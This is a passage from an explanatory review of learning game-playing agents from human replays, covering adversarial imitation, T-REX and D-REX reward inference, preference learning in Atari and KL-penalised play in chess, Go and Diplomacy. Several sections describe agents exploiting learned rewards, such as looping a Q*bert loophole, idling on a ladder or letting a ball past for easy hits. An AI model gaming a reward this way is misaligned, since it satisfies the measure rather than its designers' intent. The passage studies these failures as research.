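| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

All the agents trained for the same total time, so those trained on 50,000 levels saw each level less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more practice on each level because its play was riskier.

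They then added a reward from DRAIL, a version of GAIL whose classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) explains how the classifier computes its score, D. The network removes noise from an example twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent". D is σ(error with the agent label − error with the expert label), where σ again converts log-odds into a probability. D is therefore above 0.5 when the network restores the example more accurately with the expert label. The Mario agents' imitation reward was ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals the error with the agent label minus the error with the expert label.

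The human data consisted of 220 recordings, each made with five lives. For each style, Arimura and colleagues selected 50 for training: short runs for the runner, runs with many kills for the killer, and runs with many coins for the collector. Some recordings served more than one style, and 95 remained for testing. The full reward was

game reward + weight × imitation reward,

with weights of 1.2 for the runner, 2.9 for the killer and 2.5 for the collector. At these weights, a single action with D = 0.9 earns the killer 6.4, more than the 5 for winning the level. The imitation reward shrinks to zero as D approaches 0.5, so the game reward matters more once the agent has become hard to recognise.

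The researchers measured human-likeness by checking how often the agent's most likely action matched the person's in situations from the 95 test recordings. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's overall mix of actions and people's.

| Training | Runner | Killer | Collector | Average | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.643 |
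| DRAIL only | 35.5% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 39.7% | 0.103 |
| Game reward, then both | 38.7% | 19.2% | 39.3% | 32.4% | 0.218 |

Fine-tuning with both rewards made the agents match people's actions about 20 times as often as before. Agents trained with DRAIL alone matched them even more often, but Arimura and colleagues report that they did not gain the skill to complete levels. DRAIL alone also blurred the three styles, because the selected recordings did not separate them clearly. The agents with both rewards kept their styles better. With five lives, the killer killed 1.109 enemies for every enemy present at the start (enemies can reappear), and the collector picked up 91.5% of the coins.

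Human-likeness improved a lot, but some of the gain may come from learning which button combinations are common, rather than when people use them. The original agents' agreement of 1.5% suggests that they relied on combinations people seldom use, and the high divergence supports this. Comparing the results with those of an agent that always chose the most common human action would help separate the two effects. Arimura and colleagues also chose the three weights to maximise the same measure of agreement they report, which may have raised the results. They didn't test an agent that began as a clone, so the study doesn't show whether a lasting reward is better than pretraining on the same recordings.

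### An enemy that copies the player

In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) tested whether people notice and enjoy such imitation. They built a simplified version of Fire Emblem Heroes, a strategy game in which two teams of four units take turns on a grid of 48 tiles. Twelve experienced players each played five rounds against an enemy that followed hand-written rules. In a second session, they played against a trained agent that controlled a copy of their own team.

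The researchers trained six agents, each on one person's rounds. They flipped the map in both directions to get four examples from every recorded move. Each agent started with a policy learned by cloning, then trained on a GAIL reward combined with rewards for kills, wins and permitted moves. Six players faced the agent trained on their own play, and the other six each faced one of these agents.

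The agents moved around the map much like the players they imitated, but seldom attacked. One player noticed that the enemy "kept escaping rather than attacking", as the player had done. Smid and colleagues suggest that attacking was harder to learn because the agent had to choose both a target and a tile to attack from, and that a million training steps may have been too few. The rule-based enemy had also been hard to beat, so the recordings contained a lot of retreating, and the agents may have learned how people play when they are losing.

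Average satisfaction rose from 34.8 to 38.0 out of 45, but the change was not statistically significant in either group (p = 0.26 for players facing their own style and 0.11 for the others). Whose style the enemy copied also made no measurable difference. Everyone played the rule-based enemy first, and the second session used a different map, so even a clear increase would not have shown that imitation caused it.

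### When the classifier becomes too accurate

A classifier that identifies the agent every time gives it very little to learn from. Suppose the agent improves a move enough to raise D, the classifier's estimated probability that the move came from a replay, from 0.001 to 0.01. If the reward is −ln(1 − D), it rises by 0.009, which random variation between games can easily hide. If the reward is ln D, it rises by 2.3, but the agent also has an incentive to end the game early.

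GAIL's failure in the car-racing game may be an example. It scored no better than random play even from the easy starting position, where cloning matched the expert. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a useful classifier directly on images. In Mirror Mode, adding self-play improved the agent's results in the game, but the classifier's error soon fell almost to zero. Smid and colleagues took this as a sign of poor imitation and left self-play out of the final version.

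To limit the classifier, Peng and colleagues penalised it for reacting sharply to small changes in human examples. Removing this penalty did more harm than any other change they tested. They also trained the classifier on both the character's older movements and its latest ones. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, often worked as well as penalties designed for this purpose.

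Freezing the classifier would stop it from becoming too accurate, but the agent could then exploit its errors. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that an agent can find situations that a frozen diffusion model scores highly even though no expert would be in them. Training the model on the agent's latest play can correct such errors.

### When the agent copies only part of human play

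Peng and colleagues found that a character trained on many kinds of clip tends to imitate only a few, and may ignore movements that would suit the task better. In theory, the classifier should discourage this. Suppose people open with air units in 20% of games, as in the earlier example, but the agent now does so in only 1%. The best classifier gives D = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or 0.95, to an air opening and 0.45 to a ground opening. The reward, −ln(1 − D), is then 3.0 for air and 0.6 for ground, so the agent has a strong incentive to return to air.

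But the agent must produce a convincing air opening to collect that reward. If its attempts are clumsy, the classifier can recognise them by their other moves and give them a low D, while the agent's practised ground openings continue to earn 0.6. Peng and colleagues' characters behaved similarly when learning a front flip. They shuffled forwards instead, which kept them from falling. AlphaStar's designers dealt with variety more directly, by giving the agent a human plan to follow in some of its games.

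### When irrelevant details decide the reward

A classifier can use any difference between the replays and the agent's play, including differences that have nothing to do with skill. If the replays come from one map and the agent practises on another, the classifier can identify the agent from the scenery alone, however the agent plays. The problem can get worse as the agent improves, because its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the experts' and the classifier relies more on irrelevant differences.

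*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can recognise human demonstrations by details that have no bearing on the task. The experiments used simulated robot arms and 100 demonstrations of each task. An arm trained with GAIL could lift a block, but it failed when the researchers added two other blocks to the scene. The positions of the extra blocks helped the classifier to recognise the demonstrations.

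Their solution uses the first frames of each attempt, before either the human or the agent has done anything useful. If the classifier can tell the two apart from these frames, it must be relying on irrelevant details, so training discourages this. They also cut the agent's attempts short once it began to succeed, so the classifier would keep associating success with the human recordings. With both changes, the arms matched the human demonstrators on all four main tasks, while clones only partly solved one. An agent that received the task reward and kept the demonstrations in its training data throughout solved only one.

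Removing details from the classifier's input is simpler, but it can also remove useful information. Peng and colleagues gave their classifier only measurements of the body, with nothing about the task. When they left out joint speeds, a character that should have learned to roll lay still in one pose on the ground. First frames may also be a poor choice in a game like StarCraft II, because a player's earliest buildings are already part of the strategy the agent is supposed to copy.

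## Can a reward inferred from replays lead an agent past the players who made them?

A classifier reward such as GAIL's encourages an agent to copy the players' mistakes along with their skill. To surpass the players without a task reward, the agent needs a reward that reflects what they were trying to do, even when they failed.

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain recorded play. An agent can then train on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and may find better ways of earning it than the players did.

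### Many rewards explain the same play

Suppose the experts in the war game always save and then attack. A reward of 1 for winning would explain this, because saving and attacking wins most often. A reward of 1 for attacking after saving, whatever the result, would explain it equally well. If the game also allowed a surprise raid that won 95% of games and that no expert had tried, an agent trained on the reward for winning could discover the raid, while an agent trained on the other reward would keep saving and attacking.

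*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero for everything. Every way of playing is then equally good, so the recorded play is among the best. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) cites proofs that observed play alone cannot identify the correct reward, by Ng and Russell (2000) for perfect players and by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for imperfect ones.

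When several rewards could explain the same replays, many methods choose one that makes the recorded play look nearly perfect. This treats the players' mistakes as intentional, so an agent trained on that reward tends to play at their level.

### Learning from better and worse recordings

T-REX, the method in the first of these two papers, adds a ranking of the recordings from worst to best. If something is common in bad games and rare in good ones, the players probably wanted to avoid it.

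A network gives each screen a reward, and R is the sum of these rewards over a recording. The probability that recording *j* is better than recording *i* is

exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Training lowers −ln of this probability for every pair in which *j* ranks higher. The designer then freezes the network and trains an agent on its rewards. The recordings don't need to include actions.

Suppose three recordings of a shooting game have the same length. The table compares two rewards that the network might learn.

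| Recording | Enemies destroyed | Shots fired | Total at 1 per enemy | Total at 0.2 per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Best | 6 | 30 | 6 | 6 |

With a reward of 1 per enemy destroyed, the formula gives the middle recording an 88% chance of being better than the worst, and the best recording a 98% chance. An agent that destroys 20 enemies earns 20, more than three times the best recording's total of 6. A reward for resembling the best recording would instead be highest at six enemies.

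But a reward of 0.2 per shot gives the same totals as the reward per enemy, so it fits the ranking equally well. An agent could maximise it by firing constantly and hitting nothing. More recordings with five shots per enemy would not distinguish the two rewards. The designer needs a game with a different ratio, such as one with 40 shots and 3 enemies hit that ranks below the best recording. The reward per enemy gives this order a probability of 95%, compared with 12% for the reward per shot.

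Comparing clips of equal length also doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward for every screen raises both totals equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it gives the agent a strong incentive to prolong the game. Brown and colleagues converted the reward to a number between 0 and 1 in their Atari tests, so their agents always gained some reward by staying alive, as with an always-positive classifier reward.

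### What T-REX achieved in Atari games

For most games, the researchers drew 6,000 pairs of short clips from 12 recordings. The clip from the better recording never started earlier in its game than the clip from the worse one. Otherwise, the network might have compared a good player's opening with a weak player's later progress. They also hid the score and number of lives so the network couldn't simply read them.

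Most of the recordings came from partly trained agents. A separate test used recordings of novice human players from a public dataset. The table compares the best recording of each kind with the agent that T-REX trained from it.

| Game | Best agent recording | T-REX | Best human recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | – | – |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | – | – |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | – | – |
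| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | – | – |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | – | – |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | – | – | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | – | – | 1,360 | 551 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games when the recordings came from partly trained agents, and in three of five when they came from people. These scores are from the best of three training runs, and all the demonstrators were weak, so we can't tell from these results whether the method could surpass experts. The three clear failures were in games where the player must find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

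The rankings in these tests came from the true game scores. A designer who has the scores could train an agent on them directly, although a reward for every screen may be easier to learn from than a single result at the end. When paid workers compared videos of the agents' games, their majority choices agreed with the scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using those choices in place of the scores, T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games.

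In Space Invaders, the learned reward seems to have captured the aim of the game. The screen with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens destroyed, which no demonstrator had achieved. The agent gained the most in Q*bert, but this is much weaker evidence because the learned reward matched the score poorly. The agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no recording showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games.

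### Making worse play by adding noise

A set of replays may have no useful ranking, for example if all the players are about equally good. D-REX, the method in the second paper, creates a ranking by making a cloned policy play worse. In the Atari tests, it replaced the clone's moves with random ones at five rates, from 2% to 100%, and ranked games with fewer random moves above games with more. T-REX then learned a reward from this ranking.

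In the shooting game, random moves would destroy fewer enemies but might fire just as many shots. The ranking would then be evidence for a reward based on enemies destroyed rather than shots fired, which the three original recordings could not provide.

Brown and colleagues gave D-REX ten recordings per game from partly trained agents. It beat the best recording in six of seven Atari games, although in Q*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX scored 95 in Breakout, compared with 59 for the best recording, and 7,220 in Beam Rider, compared with 2,216. In Pong, it scored −9.5, below the best recording's 14. D-REX also did better than a plain reward of 1 for every step survived in every game except Pong, so most of its success didn't come from staying alive.

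Noise separates competent play from clumsy play, but not necessarily good strategy from bad. If every player opens with the same weak strategy, random moves disrupt that opening, so it appears most often in the highest-ranked games and the learned reward will favour it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that more noise may not always make play worse in complex games, and proposes a method that doesn't assume it does.

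Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees an agent will beat the demonstrators' average. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features. The guarantee holds if

best possible return − demonstrators' average return > *m* + 2*e*/(1 − γ),

where *e* is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and *m* measures how far the agent's play differs from the best play in those features. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of just 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. The demonstrators must therefore be more than 2 points below the best possible return, even if *m* is zero. Strong players leave less room for error than weak ones. The error must also be small in states that no player reached, which recordings can't confirm. An agent may still beat the demonstrators when the condition fails, but it has no guarantee.

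### Combining expert play with people's preferences

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept collecting human judgements while the agent learned. For each of nine Atari games, they had three to nine recordings of an expert game tester playing. The agent first learned from these recordings, then played. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a network learned a reward from the choices using the same formula as T-REX. The agent trained on that reward, and the cycle repeated with clips of its latest play.

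The recordings also stayed in the agent's replay buffer, and an extra term in the loss kept the estimated values of the tester's moves above those of other moves. Some versions also trained the reward on the recordings, automatically labeling a clip of the tester as better than a clip of the agent's early play. In most experiments, a program acted as the annotator and chose the clip with the higher game score.

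The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table gives the results for the version with automatic preferences and 6,800 simulated judgements. Its last column gives the results for a similar agent trained on the real game score instead of a learned reward.

| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Learned reward | Game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
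| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the tester was weak at both and never won a recorded game of Pong. In the six games where the tester scored in the tens of thousands, the agent fell well short. The learned reward was not always the cause, because an agent trained on the real score also fell short in five of those six. In the sixth, Hero, the agent trained on the real score beat the tester's best score, while the one trained on the learned reward reached only about half the tester's average.

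Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, though this is an estimate because the program made most of the judgements. At the researchers' rate of 750 judgements an hour, 6,800 judgements take about nine hours, while the recordings for each game lasted between 12 and 84 minutes. Without recordings, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement.

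The recordings also held some agents back. In Enduro, an agent trained without them scored 1,600. Gradually removing the loss term that favoured the tester's moves improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Breakout, automatically preferring the tester's clips lowered the score because the tester never used the strong tactic of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

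Real annotators did about as well as the program in most games, but worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, and the agent became passive.

### How agents exploit a learned reward

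Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their game score collapsed while their predicted reward rose. In the original runs, the network had kept learning alongside the agent, so annotators could mark down behaviour that exploited the predicted reward as soon as it became common. The researchers found no lasting exploitation in those runs.

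Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern more generally in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Training on a wrongly inferred reward takes the agent into situations unlike those in the data, where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a similar failure with simulated robots, mainly where the training data didn't cover situations the agent could reach, and suggests collecting new reward labels for those situations.

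This is a serious problem for T-REX and D-REX, which freeze the reward before the agent starts to train. GAIL's classifier keeps learning from the agent's play, but it penalizes any departure from human play. A frozen reward can give a new strategy a high score, but nobody checks whether that score is right, and the replays can't be used to check it because the players never used the strategy.

Some exploitation occurs because the learned reward favors being close to success. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain that people prefer a clip partly because of what they expect to happen next, but the usual formula attributes the whole preference to rewards within the clip.

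A small game shows how much harm this can do. The player waits in a hall where a door has a 1% chance of opening at each time step. Beyond the door is a ladder, where the player loses 1 point per time step, and then a treasure worth 20 points. Taking the treasure sends the player back to the hall. A player who always moves on as soon as possible needs 102 time steps per treasure on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per time step.

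If the learned reward for a step on the ladder is +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the player there, then moving on earns about 0.21 per step and staying earns 1. The agent will stay, and its true return will be −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues proved, only for a game of this form, that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst result when success is rare and valuable enough.

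T-REX may be prone to the same error, because its rule for when clips start favours rewards that rise as the game advances. One remedy is to use the learned score as the potential in potential-based shaping, so that the agent gets no reward for standing still near the goal.

### When signs of good play stop tracking success

A reward learned from ranked replays can lead an agent past the players only if the features that distinguish good play from mediocre play in the recordings still predict success at higher levels of play. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions an example from the game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin, and the mistake becomes visible only when the coin is somewhere else.

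*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards learned from rankings in a contest between two teams. People won 47 of 50 simulated games of capture the flag with boats, choosing orders such as "attack" and "guard". The researchers trained an agent to imitate this play, added noise as in D-REX, and withheld the better games to see whether the learned reward would rank them correctly.

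The D-REX reward was noisy and didn't clearly show when a team gained or lost ground. Its rule about clips treats the start of a game as the worst point, but a team that falls behind is worse off than when it started. The researchers compared whole games instead, discarded pairs in which the ranking contradicted the score, and made the reward lower at the end of a lost game than at the start. Their reward followed the score much more closely, even in games better than any in its training data. This is good evidence that a learned reward can extend beyond the recordings in a competitive game, but the researchers didn't train an agent with their reward, and the policy they tested on real boats was the clone.

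An agent can also beat its demonstrators without inferring more accurately what they wanted. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined a GAIL reward with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar situations and for departing from the demonstrations in ways that a model trained on them predicts badly. Their agents beat the demonstrators in Atari games. The researchers acknowledge that rewarding curiosity can lead an agent to pursue a goal that the demonstrations don't imply. In many Atari games, surviving and reaching new screens also earns points, so the bonuses may work well there and much less well in a game where exploring hurts performance.

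In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games. In 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game, the position with the higher current score led to the worse result. In Freeciv, a game about building an empire, this happened in 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game and 8% of pairs from the last tenth. A reward based on what looks good early in such a game will often be wrong.

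The researchers trained a language model to predict which of two positions would end with the higher score. For training data, they had the game's own bots play on from saved positions and added results from the agent's games, using no human recordings. The model chose correctly on 78% of pairs where the current score was misleading. In a controlled comparison, a version trained on such outcomes reached 61%, while one trained on another language model's preferences for the same pairs reached 39%, worse than guessing. The main model's accuracy fell from 78% to 59% under a set of rules it hadn't seen.

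Liu and colleagues turned these predictions into a potential by comparing each position with reference positions with known final scores. A fixed set of references stopped being useful once the agent's positions became better than all of them, so the researchers kept adding positions from its recent games. In training that began with 80 turns left, the agent gained 8.9 points with this reward and 5.0 with a reward for the final score alone. Over full games of 120 turns, the best agent that used the predictions finished with 23.4 points, compared with 23.3 for an agent rewarded for its current score and 23.2 for one rewarded only for its final score.

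## How does a lasting penalty for departing from human play work?

A reward inferred from replays is least reliable in situations that no player reached. A more cautious design keeps the game's own reward and penalizes the agent for departing from human play. AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent both did much better with such a penalty than without it.

### The objective and its solution

Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the human anchor gives to action *a*, π(*a*) the probability that the agent gives to it, and Q(*a*) the return the agent can expect after taking it. For a single decision, the agent maximises

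Σ π(*a*) Q(*a*) − λ · KL(π, τ).

The number λ is the price of departing from human play. At zero only the return matters, and at very high values the agent simply copies the anchor. In between, the best policy is

π\*(*a*) = τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this result as a lemma. To prove it, take logarithms of the formula, which gives Q(*a*) = λ ln(π\*(*a*)/τ(*a*)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the anchor cancel, leaving

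λ ln Z − λ · KL(π, π\*).

The agent can't change the first term. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

For two actions, the formula makes the agent's odds of choosing one over the other equal to the human odds multiplied by exp(difference in return / λ), so λ is the difference in return that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A λ of 0.3 is therefore a strong penalty when a win is worth 1, but a weak one in a game scored out of 25.

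The agent gives some probability to every action that the anchor does, so it may play a human strategy rarely but never drops it entirely. The same rule makes new strategies hard for the agent to adopt. If the anchor gives a move a probability of one in a million and λ is 0.05, the move's win rate must be 69 percentage points higher than that of the usual human move before the agent plays the two equally often.

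### Keeping air units alive

In the air-and-ground example, people open with air in 20% of games. Air wins 20% of the time before practice and 70% after, while ground wins 50%. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, these win rates are the Q-values.

The human odds of air are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With λ at 0.3, the agent's odds before practice are 0.25 × exp(−0.3/0.3), or 0.092, so it plays air in about 8% of games. The table applies the same calculation throughout. It assumes that the agent reaches these shares immediately and needs 200 games with air to master it.

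| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.05 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of air before practice | 8% | 0.06% | Falls towards zero |
| Games needed to play air 200 times | about 2,400 | about 320,000 | about 8.4 million |
| Share of air after practice | 33% | 93% | 100% in the end |
| Win rate at that share | 57% | 69% | 70% |

The strong penalty gives the agent enough practice to master air more than a hundred times sooner than the weak one. But it then keeps the agent's use of air at 33%, even though air has become the better opening, so the agent's win rate is 13 points lower than if it always played air.

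A designer can get most of both benefits by starting with λ at 0.3 and lowering it to 0.05 once the agent has practised. Lowering it also limits the damage if air turns out to be a bad strategy that never wins more than 20% of its games. In that case, the agent would win about 47% of its games overall under the strong penalty and almost 50% under the weak one. Baker and colleagues shrank their penalty this way in Minecraft. However, the designer doesn't know in advance how much practice a strategy needs, and if the penalty fades too soon, the agent gives up air just before it starts to win.

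### The penalty as a reward for each move

KL(π, τ) is the average of ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over the agent's own moves. A designer can therefore leave out the separate penalty and change the reward for each move to

*r* − λ · ln( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) ).

*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) writes the return for a whole episode as the sum of these terms. A move raises the return if the agent plays it less often than people do and lowers it if the agent plays it more often.

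This explains why the share of air stops falling at 8%. At that point, with λ at 0.3, air earns a bonus of 0.26 and ground receives a penalty of 0.04. Air is then worth 0.20 + 0.26 and ground 0.50 − 0.04, both 0.46, so the agent gains nothing by shifting further. AlphaStar's pseudo-reward for following a build order lacks this balancing effect because it doesn't grow as the agent uses the strategy less.

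In a game with many moves, the formula for the best policy still holds at each decision if Q includes the penalties the agent will incur later.

### Which policy comes first

Some designers use KL(τ, π), which puts the human policy first, instead of KL(π, τ). The choice matters most when the agent is close to abandoning something that people do. If the agent stops playing air, KL(π, τ) rises only to 0.22, a penalty of about 0.01 of a win when λ is 0.05. KL(τ, π) grows without limit as the agent's share of air approaches zero.

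Solving the example again with KL(τ, π) gives the following shares of air.

| Penalty | λ | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π, τ) | 0.3 | 8% | 33% |
| KL(τ, π) | 0.3 | 11% | 35% |
| KL(π, τ) | 0.05 | 0.06% | 93% |
| KL(τ, π) | 0.05 | 2.9% | 81% |

The two versions barely differ when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the version with the human policy first keeps the probability of opening with air nearly 50 times as high, but it still makes the agent open with ground in a fifth of its games after air has become the better opening. It also penalizes new moves less, because a move that people never make adds nothing to the sum directly, and the penalty grows only when the agent takes probability away from human moves.

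Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, compared both directions of the penalty in chess. They took a network that had learned to copy a search program, not human players, and trained it further through self-play, with the original network as the anchor. Without a penalty, the agent collapsed onto a single opening line, and its probability of producing a complete mate in five fell to 7% of the original network's. With the anchor first, it became more likely than the original to find mates of every length tested. With the agent first, it concentrated its play about twice as heavily and lost some of the hardest solutions. The two versions were statistically tied in playing strength, so the direction affected what the agent retained more clearly than how well it played.

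### Where the anchor applies

Designers usually compute the penalty in the situations the agent reaches, so it can correct habits that appear only in the agent's own games. But the model of human play may make confident, wrong predictions in positions unlike those in the replays it was trained on.

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that cloned policies in simulated walking and hand-movement tasks were most certain where they had no data. A cloned policy in these tasks outputs a bell curve over possible movements, which should widen away from the demonstrations to reflect greater uncertainty. Instead, the curves narrowed almost to a point. With KL(π, τ), a curve one tenth as wide makes the penalty for the same departure about 100 times as large, and these large penalties made learning slow and unstable.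 When the researchers replaced the clone with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, their agents clearly outperformed existing methods.

The same thing could happen in a game with separate moves. Suppose an anchor puts 99.9% of its probability on a bad move, and the agent always plays a good move that has the other 0.1%. With λ at 0.05, the agent's penalty is equal to 0.35 of a win. If the anchor had split its probability evenly between the two moves, the penalty would have been 0.035.

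### Searching close to human play

The penalty can also guide an agent as it chooses moves, with no further training. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this approach in piKL, a method introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations from the current position and spends more time on promising ones. When a cloned policy guides the search, the search approximately maximises expected return minus a KL penalty for departing from that policy. A single setting controls how strongly the cloned policy influences the search.

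Jacob and colleagues tested how often the search chose the move a person had played. The chess clones were trained on about 10 million online games per rating group, and the Go clone on 73,000 professional games.

| Weight on the clone's suggestions | Chess, rated about 1100 | Chess, rated about 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 51.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
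| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the gains in strength are large. Some settings predicted human moves better than the clone did and beat it in more than 90% of games. Departing from the clone can therefore make an agent more human-like. Good players calculate ahead, and a clone that chooses moves without searching copies this poorly. The best setting for predicting stronger chess players also let the search depart further from the clone, which fits this explanation. When the penalty was too weak, the search became less human-like than the clone in all three columns.

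These experiments measured strength only against the clone itself, which plays well below the 1900-rated players it imitates.

### From board games to Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and a player who gets no help from others rarely does well. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

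Ordinary tree search doesn't work with simultaneous moves. The Diplomacy version of piKL takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a human clone, then simulates the turn many times. In each round it samples everyone's orders and updates the average value Q of each alternative. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the rule for the next round's probabilities as

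π(*a*) ∝ exp( (Q(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ) ),

where κ shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is close to zero, this is the same solution as before, τ(*a*) · exp(Q(*a*)/λ).

In Jacob and colleagues' tests, search with a λ of 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. With a λ of 0.001, search scored about 5% higher than it did without a penalty and predicted orders about 6% more accurately. In a mixed pool of eight agents, this version averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for the clone. The difference between the two searches could be due to chance, but the penalty did not lower the average score.

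### Why partners need shared conventions

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, without any knowledge of how people play. This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation.

Suppose two players score a point if they both go left or both go right, and 90% of people go left. Self-play rewards both conventions equally, so an agent trained that way may learn to always go right. It would then score every time with a copy of itself, but with only 10% of people.

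Pretraining would solve this small problem, because a clone already goes left most of the time and self-play would strengthen the habit. But a large game has many such conventions. If both copies drift away from a convention together, their score may not fall, so the task reward gives them no reason to return. A lasting penalty gives them a reason, and it can be small because the human convention is as good as any other.

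Bakhtin and colleagues built a Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, that keeps the penalty throughout self-play. Their method, DiL-piKL, draws λ at random for each player in each round of the simulation. A player with a high λ plays much like the clone, and one with a low λ plays closer to the best strategy. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ but models the other players as having a mix of values. Training used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 for one version, Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 and 0.1 for the other, Diplodocus-High.

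The researchers compared these agents with others that used the same network design. They filled each game's seven places at random from a varied population.

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting policy and value function | 15% |
| BRBot | Other players copy people | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | As DNVI, but self-play keeps using the human policy to propose moves | 20% |
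| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout | 29% |

DNVI, the pretraining-only agent, scored about half as much as Diplodocus. The agents also differed in how they searched during a game, so Bakhtin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using the same search for every agent. DNVI and DORA again did far worse than Diplodocus-High, and their predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. This is some of the clearest evidence that the effect of human pretraining can fade during self-play.

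### Diplodocus against people

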